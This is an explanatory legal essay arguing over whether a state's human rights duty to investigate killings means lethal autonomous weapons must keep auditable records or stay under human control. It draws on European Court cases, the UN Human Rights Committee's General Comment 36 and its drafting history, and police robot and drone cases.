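# The duty to investigate killings as a reason for auditable weapons or human control over lethal force

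## Killing by the state outside war, and the duty to investigate it

International human rights law obliges a state to investigate any death that its police, soldiers or other agents may have caused unlawfully. Lawyers call this duty the procedural limb of the right to life. It usually applies after someone has died, but some lawyers argue that it also limits what a state may do beforehand. If a weapon selects and attacks people by itself, and nobody can later find out why it attacked, the state cannot properly investigate the killings. On this argument, the state must either build the weapon to keep records an investigator can use or have a human make each decision to kill. Critics reply that a duty to investigate deaths cannot make a weapon unlawful.

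The closest documented case outside war is from Dallas, Texas. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers at a downtown rally. Police then killed Johnson with a robot carrying explosives, which was a first for any US law enforcement agency, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). More than a year later a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, declined to charge the officers. The prosecutor said a grand jury must examine every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The authorities nevertheless withheld evidence, including the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations with Johnson.

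Police officers chose the Dallas robot's target. Bomb-disposal robots of this kind carry cameras, and a person steers them from a distance (Fortune, 2016). An investigator could therefore ask the officers what they had seen, what they feared and why they had given up on talking. If the robot's software had instead classified Johnson as a threat and set off the charge, the officers could have explained why they switched the robot on, but not why it attacked this man at that moment. Perhaps nobody could have explained that unless the software had kept a record.

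### When a state may kill

The main source of the right to life is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a global treaty, under which "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The European, American and African human rights treaties contain similar articles. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, wrote that when police kill someone, the state must show that the killing met every one of a set of conditions, and that failing any one makes it arbitrary. Heyns relied heavily on the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, a 1990 UN text that is not a treaty but that courts and governments widely accept as a statement of the law.

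A published domestic law that meets international standards must authorise the force. The force must also be strictly necessary, which means that no gentler method would work, the officer uses no more force than the situation requires, and the threat is immediate, which Heyns describes as "a matter of seconds, not hours". Finally, the force must be proportionate. Heyns pictures necessity as a ladder of increasing force and proportionality as the limit on how high an officer may climb. Only the protection of life can justify intentional killing. Police may not shoot a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if the thief will otherwise get away.

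The last main condition is precaution. The state must plan ahead, and train and equip its forces, so that officers are rarely in a position where they are about to shoot, because by then it is often too late to save anyone. Heyns adds that the state must not discriminate in its use of force.

The wording of Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights looks more permissive. It allows force that is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the Convention, has removed much of the difference through its rulings. Its *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025) cites *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), in which it ruled out potentially lethal force to arrest a person who poses no threat to life or limb and is not suspected of a violent offence.

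Armed conflict has its own rules, known as international humanitarian law. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, even if those fighters are not threatening anyone at the time. They must not target civilians, but an attack that incidentally kills civilians can be lawful if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The right to life continues to apply in war, although the European Court interprets it in light of these rules.

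The difference between the rules on killing in war and outside it matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz 2026) reports that two years earlier, near Bakhmut in Ukraine, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drones' Ukrainian maker said of the area chosen for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The law of war may permit that if everyone in the area is an enemy soldier. A police force could not justify it, because it must justify each death by the threat that the particular person posed. The first reported civilian deaths from a fully AI-guided drone in that war came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three people (Yildirim 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have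 Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). Evidence about autonomous killing thus comes from war, but the strictest rules on killing and the clearest duty to investigate it apply in peacetime.

### Three duties under one right

The right to life gives a state three separate duties: not to kill arbitrarily, to protect life, and to investigate deaths in which it may have breached either of the first two.

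The duty to protect requires the state to pass laws that define when its agents may shoot, train those agents, and check who receives a firearm. The state must also take reasonable steps against a known and immediate danger to someone's life. This is an obligation of means, so the state is responsible if it fails to take those steps, but a death alone does not prove a breach. The duty also extends to the choice of weapons. In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), on the storming of a school in Beslan where terrorists held hostages, the European Court said that domestic rules must exclude weapons and ammunition "that carry unwarranted consequences". Human rights law can therefore restrict a state's choice of weapon without relying on the duty to investigate, and anyone who wants to derive a restriction from that duty has to show what it adds.

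A state's failure to investigate a killing can be a violation in its own right. Heyns notes that courts have repeatedly found states in violation for not investigating effectively, even where the evidence could not firmly tie the killing to the state.

### McCann and the origin of the duty

The European Court of Human Rights first spelled out the duty to investigate in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces unit, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and that any of them could set it off by pressing a button. The soldiers saw hand movements that they took for an attempt to do so, and fired until the suspects could no longer move. The suspects were carrying no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

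The Convention contains no express duty to investigate, but the judges inferred one. They reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing "would be ineffective, in practice, if there existed no procedure for reviewing" the use of lethal force. They read the duty to protect life together with the state's general duty to secure Convention rights to everyone in its jurisdiction, and concluded that the two require "some form of effective official investigation" when state agents kill. The argument from investigation to weapon design relies on the same kind of inference, that the duty to investigate may itself be ineffective without evidence.

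The judges found that the United Kingdom had not breached the new duty. A public inquest had sat for nineteen days and heard seventy-nine witnesses, and lawyers for the families had cross-examined soldiers, police and planners. The judges declined to say what form an investigation must take in general.

The judges did find, by ten votes to nine, that the killings themselves violated the right to life. They faulted the operation rather than the soldiers, because they accepted that the soldiers had believed what they were told, and force can be lawful when an agent acts on an honest belief, held for good reasons, that later proves mistaken. Tan (1995) reported in *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* that the authorities had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence and had passed it to men trained to shoot to kill.

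In *McCann*, the legality of the shooting depended on what the soldiers believed and why, which the inquest learned largely by questioning them. An autonomous weapon holds no honest belief and cannot testify. But the decisive failure in *McCann* happened before anyone fired, among the people who prepared the operation, and investigators could still question those people if a machine had done the shooting.

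### What counts as an effective investigation

Later cases supplied the standards that *McCann* left open. Heyns draws the usual list from *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005):

- the state opens an official investigation itself, without waiting for a complaint;
- the investigators are independent of those implicated;
- the investigation is capable of determining whether the force was justified in the circumstances;
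- it begins promptly and proceeds with reasonable speed; and
- the public can scrutinise it to some degree.

The European Court also expects investigators to involve the victim's close family as far as needed to protect their interests. Heyns adds that police must report each use of firearms, and that investigators should look for responsibility up the chain of command.

The Dallas inquiry seems to have met these standards only in part. A grand jury reviewed the killing, but its decision came more than eighteen months afterwards, and the public could not see some of the most important evidence. An inquiry can fail even with a human at the controls, since a human witness helps only if investigators can make that witness answer. In Londonderry in 1996, Dermot McShane was sheltering behind a piece of hoarding when an army vehicle drove over it, and he died of his injuries. According to Amnesty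 International UK's *McShane v the United Kingdom*, the European Court found that the investigation was neither independent nor expeditious, and that nobody could compel the driver to testify at the inquest.

An opaque weapon most directly threatens the third item on the list, the capacity to establish whether the force was justified. Even fully independent investigators may be unable to establish this if the state can give them no evidence. When the facts lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, the European Court may place the burden on the government to give a convincing explanation, and may draw strong inferences if it fails to disclose crucial documents. A government that could not explain why its weapon had fired would probably fare badly under this rule. It therefore has a practical reason to keep records, but the rule does not create a separate legal duty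 to build weapons that produce them.

### Autonomous weapons, and where police use comes close

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Writers often classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human *in* the loop, the machine attacks only when a person orders it to. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, it attacks without supervision. The definition used here covers the second and third categories, since in both the machine can attack without a person's order.

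Border guns come closest to this definition outside open battle. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, describes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed and South Korea placed along the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. It could detect an intruder, give a spoken warning and recognise a gesture of surrender. Some commentators classed it as on-the-loop, able in principle to decide to shoot, but Samsung disputed this. This 2017 account does not show how South Korea runs its border guns now. The zone is also an awkward example of peacetime, because the two Koreas signed an armistice but never a peace treaty. Spagnolo also mentions driverless Israeli vehicles, apparently unarmed, that patrolled the Gaza border.

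American police robots are more clearly outside war, but the armed ones in public debate have mostly been remote-controlled. San Francisco approved their use for deadly force in 2022 (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*) and banned it later that year. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a ban on weaponised robots that would have covered the police, leaving officers free to use armed remotely operated devices (DroneXL, 2024). In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026), Guariglia wrote that lawmakers and residents across the United States were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. Companies are moving closer to this market. The digital rights group EFF points to pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida schools for drones that would crash into an attacker or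 fire irritants.

The Massachusetts House of Representatives' bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would outlaw most weaponised robots, including those that act on sensor data without an operator's command. Police could still use them for bomb disposal, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger. Each police agency would have to report every use publicly, with its time, target, objective and permitted reason. Investigators could learn from these reports that police used a robot and for what purpose, but the bill would not require a record of how the robot's software reached a decision. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the bill was still pending on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the formal session was due to end.

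Drone strikes in Haiti show that a state can defeat an investigation without using autonomous weapons. Haitian security forces began attacking gangs with small explosive drones in March 2025 and killed more than 1,200 people in under a year, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to a Human Rights Watch count reported by Reuters (2026). Peoples Dispatch (2026), citing the same research, reports that a strike on the Simon Pelé neighbourhood of Port-au-Prince on 20 September 2025 killed nine children aged 3 to 12. The task force behind the strikes includes private contractors and sits outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who is operating the drones and under what legal framework. An investigator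 there needs to know who carried out the strikes and on whose orders before asking about software.

### Deaths abroad

A state owes all three duties to people on its own territory. Whether it owes them to people elsewhere depends mainly on control. The European Convention protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", which the European Court has extended to foreign territory that the state's forces effectively control and to people under its agents' control. The Court went further in *Carter v. Russia* (2021), holding Russia responsible for the polonium poisoning of a defector in the United Kingdom.

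Attacks from the air are harder to bring under human rights treaties, because the attacking state may control neither the ground nor the person it kills. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), the Court refused for this reason to hear a complaint about NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station. *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) concerned an air strike in Afghanistan that a German officer had ordered. In that case the Court held that Germany had to investigate the deaths effectively, partly because German law and the law of war already required it to, and found that it had done so. A state can therefore have a duty to investigate a death abroad even where a court has not decided that its duty not to kill applies. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant takes a broad view of control, while the United States has long denied that the Covenant binds it outside its own territory.

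## What General Comment 36 says about investigations and autonomous weapons

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, addresses both investigations and autonomous weapons in *General comment No. 36* (2019), a 70-paragraph document on the right to life. A general comment is the Committee's written interpretation of part of the treaty. The Committee adopted this one on 30 October 2018 and issued the edited version the following year. Lawyers who argue that autonomous weapons must be auditable can find support in it, but only by combining passages that the Committee never expressly connected.

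The paragraph numbers changed during drafting, so older commentary may cite the same passages by different numbers. Paragraph 65 of the adopted text, on new weapons, was paragraph 13 in the July 2016 draft and paragraph 12 in the April 2018 draft. Paragraph 64, on armed conflict, was earlier numbered 67.

### The duty to investigate

In paragraph 13, the Committee expects states to take all necessary measures to prevent arbitrary killings by police officers and by soldiers doing police work. These measures include laws on lethal force, careful planning of operations, less-lethal equipment, and "mandatory reporting, review and investigation of lethal incidents and other life-threatening incidents". The Committee thus treats investigation partly as a way to prevent further unlawful killings. This supports the view that the duty to investigate should influence what a state does before anyone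 dies. But the paragraph does not require a weapon to leave any particular evidence.

Under paragraph 27, a state must investigate when it knows, or should have known, of a potentially unlawful killing, and also when potentially lethal force put someone's life at serious risk, even if the person survived. If a police robot fired at a bystander and missed, the state would have to investigate. The Committee derives the duty mainly from the obligation to protect life, much as the European Court did in *McCann*. It says that a criminal investigation is normally necessary and that investigators should examine the legal responsibility of superiors. When an autonomous weapon fires without a person pulling the trigger, superiors may be the only people whose responsibility investigators can examine.

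Paragraph 28 sets standards much like the European Court's, including independence, promptness and public scrutiny. The state should let the victim's family present evidence, and should publish its findings, redacting only what is absolutely necessary. It must also take appropriate measures to establish the truth, including "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals" and the procedures its forces followed before, during and after the killing.

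Those words about reasons are the Comment's best support for auditable weapons. If software chose the victim, some of the reasons may exist only in the software. But the Committee probably did not have this problem in mind. Its footnote cites a 2010 UN study by Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as UN expert, about targeted killings ordered by people. The phrase "appropriate measures" also suggests an obligation of means, so a state that made every reasonable effort to learn why its weapon fired, and failed, would not automatically be in breach.

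Paragraph 29 gives states a particular duty to investigate alleged violations whenever their authorities seem to have used firearms or other potentially lethal force outside "the immediate context of ...". The Committee made no exception for force that a machine applies. States cannot suspend the duty in an emergency, because paragraph 67 lists investigation among the safeguards of the right to life that emergency measures must not weaken.

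In war, states *must* investigate alleged or suspected violations of the right to life under paragraph 64, following the standards in paragraphs 27 and 28. The wording on disclosure is weaker, as states *should*, in general, disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

### The paragraph on autonomous weapons

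Under the first sentence of paragraph 65, states "must always consider" how weapons affect the right to life. A footnote refers to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war that requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The Committee went further than that treaty by including sales and weapons already in service. But the duty is only to consider a weapon's effects, so a state can meet it and still buy the weapon.

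The second sentence introduces autonomous weapon systems as an example. It describes them as "lacking in human compassion and judgment" and says that developing them raises difficult legal and ethical questions. This description might cover only the worst systems, in which case a manufacturer could argue that its own product has good judgment and so falls outside the paragraph. Or it might cover all autonomous weapons, because no machine has *human* compassion. The second reading fits the drafting debate better, because the member in charge of the text told colleagues that such systems did not have human compassion. The Committee did not define "autonomous weapon system", so it is unclear how much human supervision would take a weapon outside the paragraph.

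The Committee included questions "relating to legal responsibility for their use" among the difficult questions raised by autonomous weapons, but did not answer them. This is the closest paragraph 65 comes to discussing investigations, though responsibility is a separate matter. A government could accept responsibility for every death its weapon causes and still be unable to tell a family why the weapon fired. Investigators might also reconstruct every step of an attack and find nobody whom a court could convict.

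In the third sentence, the Committee concludes that such systems "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, "unless it has been established" that using them would comply with Article 6 and any other relevant international rules.

A state that meets this condition may deploy the weapon, so the condition is not a ban. But the state must first show that using the weapon would be lawful, and opponents do not have to prove otherwise. States usually have more freedom than this. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found no rule making the legality of using a weapon depend on specific authorisation.

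The burden may be easy to meet, though, because the words "it has been established" do not specify who must establish the point, to whom, or on what evidence. Paragraph 65 does not mention independence, so a defence ministry could review its own autonomous weapon in secret, find it lawful and claim to have met the condition. The Committee was stricter about less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers and rubber bullets. It said in paragraph 14 that states should submit them to "strict independent testing" and monitor their effects. The Committee was also stricter about unnatural deaths in custody. In paragraph 29, it presumes that the authorities killed arbitrarily, and only a proper investigation can rebut the presumption.

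The word "and" in "developed and put into operation" may matter too. In April 2018 the proposed text read "developed *or* put into operation", which would have required proof of lawfulness before development, and that would be hard to provide for a weapon that does not yet exist. With "and", a state can argue that it may build and test a system as long as it does not deploy it.

### How the Committee arrived at this wording

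Work on the Comment began in 2015 under two rapporteurs, the members who prepare a draft and lead the debate on it. They were Yuval Shany, an Israeli law professor, and Nigel Rodley, a British human rights lawyer who died before the work was finished. An early version of the weapons paragraph dealt with developing "lethal autonomous robotics" for military operations, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*. Heyns had used this term for autonomous weapons in a 2013 report.

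By 12 July 2016 the members still disagreed about the paragraph's last sentence, so they put it in square brackets. Shany had added a reference to peacetime. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), he justified this by citing the Dallas police's use of a robot to kill Micah Johnson the previous week. The robot was not autonomous, but the killing helped extend the paragraph from the battlefield to policing.

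The UN Human Rights Committee finished its first reading in July 2017 and invited comments. Its *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) covers the main debate that followed, on 3 April 2018. The weapons paragraph had drawn many submissions from states and civil society. Some states argued that new weapons were a matter for the law of war and outside the Committee's mandate. The Committee replied that it was concerned with weapons that affect the right to life. Some submissions proposed deleting all the bracketed text, and others only the reference to development.

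Others asked the Committee for more. Two suggestions, both unattributed in the record, were that states should not deploy fully autonomous weapons at all and that the Comment should cover law enforcement. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, wanted the paragraph to cover arms sales, and the Committee agreed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) had called on every state to adopt a national moratorium, as Heyns had recommended in his report. The Committee cited that report in its footnote to the final sentence but did not adopt the moratorium.

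Shany opposed a ban. He said that autonomous weapons lack human compassion but also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead soldiers to commit war crimes. He added that they can be more precise than traditional weapons and that in many areas their judgment is no worse than a person's. Heyns, by then a member of the Committee, thought that some colleagues might favour a complete ban but that there was no consensus for one. He wanted a text that would still be relevant in ten or twenty years.

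Olivier de Frouville, a French member, took a harder line on the weapons, arguing that one that operated with no significant human intervention, and with incalculable consequences, would be incompatible with the right to life. He nevertheless proposed deleting the final sentence, because the Committee had no experience of the subject and others were already discussing it elsewhere. The Chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was also reluctant to keep it and noted that some states wanted it removed. Heyns replied that without it the Committee would raise a concern and offer no guidance. He thought the sentence set no new standard and only reaffirmed that any use of these weapons must comply with international law.

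The Committee reached the final wording through several small compromises. Sarah Cleveland, an American member, worried that the phrase "*fully* autonomous weapons systems" implied that even these might one day pass the test. The Committee dropped "fully", which Shany noted would also make the text cover more weapons. Cleveland proposed that states "must not" put the weapons into operation "until" their lawfulness was established. Shany preferred "unless", and said that if the Committee chose "must" it would have to drop the reference to development. The Committee kept the reference and settled for "should". Cleveland persuaded the Committee to refer to "relevant" rather than "existing" norms to allow for new law, so a weapon that passes the test today could fail it under a later treaty.

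### The missing link

Paragraphs 27 and 28, on investigations, refer the reader to paragraph 64, on investigations in war, which refers back to them. Paragraph 65, on autonomous weapons, refers to none of the three, and its footnotes cite only Article 36 and Heyns's 2013 report. It comes directly after paragraph 64 because of a late edit. In October 2018 Shany moved it there from near the beginning, along with the paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, because both fitted better in the part on other areas of law. Nobody mentioned investigation when the members debated the weapons paragraph on 3 April.

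Mauro Politi, the Italian member, came close to making the connection in a different debate. The draft paragraph on armed conflict had required states to disclose their criteria for attacks, subject to compelling security considerations. Several states objected that they could not disclose individual targeting decisions during large-scale fighting, so Shany suggested that they disclose "where possible". According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018), Politi objected that this wording would exclude autonomous weapons controlled by artificial intelligence. The record does not include his reasoning. He may have feared that a state would call disclosure impossible because it did not know how its own system chose targets.

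The Committee then adopted Cleveland's alternative, that states "should, in general" disclose. Politi's remark shows that at least one member connected AI weapons with transparency. But the remark was about what states tell the public about their attacks, not what evidence investigators can obtain. The adopted paragraph does not mention AI.

Shany, who steered the weapons paragraph through the Committee, has since written about it as a scholar. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) read it as focusing on compassion, judgment and legal responsibility. They do not list investigation, although they add that the Committee's list of difficult questions is not exhaustive. They argue for human control over weapons even if machines follow the law of war better than soldiers do, mainly on the ground of human dignity, including a person's freedom to hold back when the law would allow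 them to kill. Shany now supports a stricter rule than the Committee's, but his reasons have little to do with investigating deaths.

The Comment can still support the argument from investigation. Paragraph 27 makes investigation part of the protection that Article 6 gives, and paragraph 65 requires proof that a weapon's use conforms with Article 6. Together, they may mean that a state has to show in advance that it could properly investigate the deaths its weapon might cause. This reading is reasonable, but an opponent can answer that paragraph 65 concerns the use of the weapon, while the duty to investigate concerns what the state does afterwards. The text does not settle the question.

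### Firmer rules on protests and African policing

The Committee went further two years later in General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly. Heyns was also its rapporteur, and the revised draft drew 54 formal submissions, according to UN Geneva (2020). In the version adopted in July 2020, the Committee ruled out fully autonomous weapons for policing assemblies. It defined them as systems that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention once the police have deployed them. The rule applies even if a weapon is accurate or keeps excellent records.

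The rule is firmer than paragraph 65 but much narrower, because it applies only to assemblies. A police force that wanted to use an autonomous weapon against a hostage-taker in a private house would still face only the condition in General Comment 36. The rule also restores the word "fully", which the Committee had removed in 2018, so it might not cover a weapon that attacks by itself while a person supervises it, if that supervision counts as meaningful.

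The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African human rights charter, adopted its own General Comment 3 on the right to life in November 2015. Heyns also helped to draft it. The comment covers policing in general and requires that, where police use advanced technology, officers remain personally in control of the actual release of force, in a way that can ensure respect for the rights of each individual and of the public. A weapon that fired by itself would not meet this standard, even if it recorded every calculation.

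For armed conflict, the African Commission requires "meaningful human control" over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force. This is looser than requiring a person to control each use of force, since a commander might meaningfully control a weapon by limiting where and when it operates.

The African Commission refers to the rights of the people whom the force might affect, and the Committee, writing about assemblies, is concerned with lethal force that no human meaningfully controls. Neither text bases its rule on the duty to investigate. The two texts are strong evidence that human rights bodies want a person in charge of police weapons, but weak evidence that the duty to investigate is the reason. Heyns worked on all three general comments, so their agreement also partly reflects one scholar's influence.

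### How much legal weight the comments carry

The Covenant gives the Committee the power to issue general comments but does not make them binding, and states do not vote on them. In *Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but had no obligation to follow it. IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018) quotes Shany, who chaired the Committee by the time the Comment came out, calling the Comment a "rich and authoritative statement" of states' obligations. It also says that the Committee speaks for itself and not for the United Nations.

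The members did not fully agree on the Comment's purpose. Iwasawa held that a general comment should codify interpretations the Committee had already reached in its decisions, not create new standards. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3561st meeting* (2018) shows that other members took a broader view on the day of adoption. Politi said that the Comment was also meant to develop human rights law, and the Greek member Photini Pazartzis described it as a balance of codification and progressive development.

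On Iwasawa's view, some paragraphs of the Comment deserve more weight than others. The Committee supported its paragraphs on investigation with many of its own decisions in individual cases, from the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Russia and elsewhere, so a government that rejected those paragraphs would be rejecting decades of settled practice. The Committee had no such decisions on autonomous weapons, and two of its members said it had little or no experience of the subject. The duty to investigate is therefore a better-established basis for an argument than the sentence on autonomous weapons, which is closer to expert advice.

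Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the closing paragraphs on war and aggression, and the latter two said that the Committee was exceeding its mandate. France accepted that the Committee could discuss the subject but found the text too broad. None of these objections concerned autonomous weapons. In the April 2018 debate, Shany said that "some States" had complained about the weapons paragraph, but the record does not show which ones.

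More generally, the United States has long maintained that the Committee's interpretations do not bind states. It also holds that the Covenant does not apply outside its borders. This conflicts with paragraph 63, which extends the right to life to people abroad whose lives a state's military or other activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. If an American autonomous weapon killed someone overseas, the Committee would probably expect the United States to investigate under the Covenant, and the United States would deny that the Covenant applied.

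## What it means for a killing to be investigable

A killing is investigable if an independent investigator can find out what physically happened, why force was used, who was responsible and whether the killing met the legal test. These questions are close to the standard that the European Court of Human Rights set in *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), which requires an adequate investigation to be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified and identifying those responsible. The Court did not list the reason for the force separately, but investigators can seldom decide whether force was justified without knowing why it was used.

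Investigability is a property of a particular use of force rather than of a weapon. The same gun may kill two people and leave only one of the deaths investigable, for instance because its camera failed the second time. Investigability also differs from the duty to investigate, which is only an obligation of means, so a state can fully meet it even if the evidence turns out not to exist.

### The evidence each question needs

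To establish what physically happened, investigators need the body, the scene and anyone who saw the killing. *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (OHCHR, 2017), the UN human rights office's manual for such inquiries, requires them at a minimum to try to identify the victim, preserve material evidence, find witnesses, and determine the cause, manner, place and time of death. Whether a person or a machine fired makes little difference to this part of the investigation, because the wound is the same either way.

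The reason for using force is harder to establish. If a person fired, investigators need to know what that person saw, how they understood it and what orders they had. They can question the shooter and compare the answers with radio recordings, briefing notes and other witnesses' accounts. If software chose the target, investigators need to know what its sensors detected, how it classified the target and what settings it was using. OHCHR already says investigators should recover digital evidence from computers, cameras and other electronic devices, a category broad enough to cover a weapon's memory.

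Responsibility for a killing extends beyond the person who fired. OHCHR expects investigators to look for complicit superiors, for policies and systemic failures that contributed to the death, and for reasonable measures that might have prevented it. They need orders, duty rosters, training files and contracts, and the legal power to make people hand them over. With an autonomous weapon, they may also have to question developers, testers and buyers. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn that when so many people are involved, it may be difficult to determine when and where any one of them broke a rule. Their subject is the law of war, but the same problem would arise if a police force bought such a weapon.

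To apply the legal test, investigators must decide whether the threat was immediate and whether a less forceful method would have worked. They need evidence of what the police could have done but did not, such as giving a warning or attempting an arrest. They also need to know how the threat looked at the time, since *McCann* allows for honest mistakes.

### How investigability differs from related ideas

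A system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and check its actions from preserved records. Suppose a border gun stores every image and calculation, but the defence ministry classifies the files and lets only its own engineers read them. The gun is technically auditable, but its killings are not investigable because no independent investigator can use the records. Similarly, in *McCann*, a case about killings by human soldiers, the government issued certificates that kept details of the soldiers' training out of the inquest. The European Court of Human Rights later could not tell whether anyone had taught them to consider wounding a suspect instead of killing.

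Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the data, software, settings and people that produced it. A manufacturer might prove which software version was running, who chose its settings and which officer switched the weapon on. But if the images are gone, investigators still cannot say whether the victim was raising a rifle or surrendering. Bo and colleagues think that digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace conduct to people, and that opaque AI could make it harder. They add that the practical effect is not well understood.

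A system is explainable if people can understand why it produced a given output. A gun that fires at any warm, human-sized shape crossing a line is explainable, but if it keeps no images and nobody sees the shot, investigators may be unable to establish what the victim was doing.

Public transparency is a separate matter, because a judge could examine secret targeting software in private and reach a sound conclusion. The European Court accepts that police reports and investigative files may sometimes stay confidential, as long as the family and the public get enough access at some stage. OHCHR allows only strictly necessary limits on transparency, and none that would let those responsible for an unlawful killing escape justice. But four of the 23 states that commented on the draft of General Comment 36 criticised what the UN Human Rights Committee had written about transparency, according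 to Tan (2022), *The duty to investigate in situations of armed conflict*.

Accountability means somebody answers for a death, for example through a trial or dismissal. Investigators can do their work well without any individual facing trial, as happened after London police killed Jean Charles de Menezes.

### Honest mistakes by a human shooter

Police shot de Menezes on the London Underground in July 2005 after surveillance officers mistook him for a terrorist suspect, according to the Council of Europe's *Grand Chamber judgment Armani Da Silva v the United Kingdom* (2016). The two officers who fired said they feared he was about to set off a bomb. Prosecutors charged only the office of the police commissioner, as the officers' employer, under a workplace-safety law. De Menezes's cousin complained to the European Court that the authorities had prosecuted no individual officer. She did not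 ask the court to rule on the killing itself.

The investigation into the killing of de Menezes was very thorough. An independent police complaints body kept more than 800 exhibits and took nearly 890 witness statements, and the family's lawyers could cross-examine all 71 witnesses at the inquest. Hard drives were missing from the train, and someone may have altered the surveillance log, but the European Court of Human Rights concluded that neither problem had proved central. Investigators had many people to question, including the two officers who fired. If an autonomous gun had killed de Menezes, a missing hard drive could have mattered much more.

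The main dispute was about the officers' state of mind. Under *McCann*, an honest mistake must be based on good reasons. English law seemed more lenient, because an officer who honestly feared an attack had a defence even if the fear was unreasonable. The cousin argued that this had stopped investigators from properly examining whether the officers had good reasons. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public body that intervened in the case, wanted an objective standard that would require officers to make reasonable attempts to establish the facts before shooting.

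*Grand Chamber* (2016) reports that the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint by 13 votes to four. The Court said the main question is whether the person who used force honestly and genuinely believed it was necessary. Investigators should judge the person's reasons from that person's own point of view, mainly to test whether the belief was honest, since a very odd belief is hard to accept as sincere. The Court added that it had never accepted a belief in self-defence as honest and then found a violation because the reasons for the belief were poor.

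After *Armani Da Silva*, a human shooter's state of mind is one of the most important facts in an investigation. The victim's cousin argued that prosecutors should watch the officers give evidence before deciding whether to charge them, because the officers' honesty and credibility were decisive. The Court did not require this, since independent investigators had already interviewed the witnesses and lawyers had questioned them at the inquest. Without a human shooter, investigators may have nobody whose honesty they can test.

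### Whose belief counts when nobody chose the target

Even if the machine's own assessment counts as a belief, the main question in *Armani Da Silva*, whether the belief was honest, makes no sense for a machine. A system that reports a 91% probability that a man is armed has something like a belief, since the estimate responds to evidence and can be wrong, but the system cannot be honest or dishonest. Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that there is a deeper difference, which is that humans know when an action is right and robots do not. Devitt retells a story from the former soldier Paul Scharre about a young girl herding goats who circled his sniper team in Afghanistan and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, although a machine programmed to kill might have treated her as a lawful target.

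The programmer's beliefs are about types of situation. A programmer may honestly think that people who carry long metal objects towards a guard post at night are usually dangerous, but that is not a belief about the particular man who was carrying one. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study of sentry weapons, stresses that lethal force outside war must be justified in the actual circumstances of each case. A programmer who finished work months earlier knew nothing about those circumstances.

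The commander who switches the gun on is a better candidate, since this person may know the place, the recent threats and the weapon's error rate, and may honestly believe that it will fire only at attackers. But investigators would probably judge the commander as a planner, not a shooter, and in *McCann* the European Court of Human Rights judged planners much more strictly. The families had argued that the court must not look only at the soldiers, who might be acquitted because they had honestly believed false information. One soldier had looked briefly at the suspects' car and thought that a bomb could not be ruled out, but the men who fired were told that there definitely was one.

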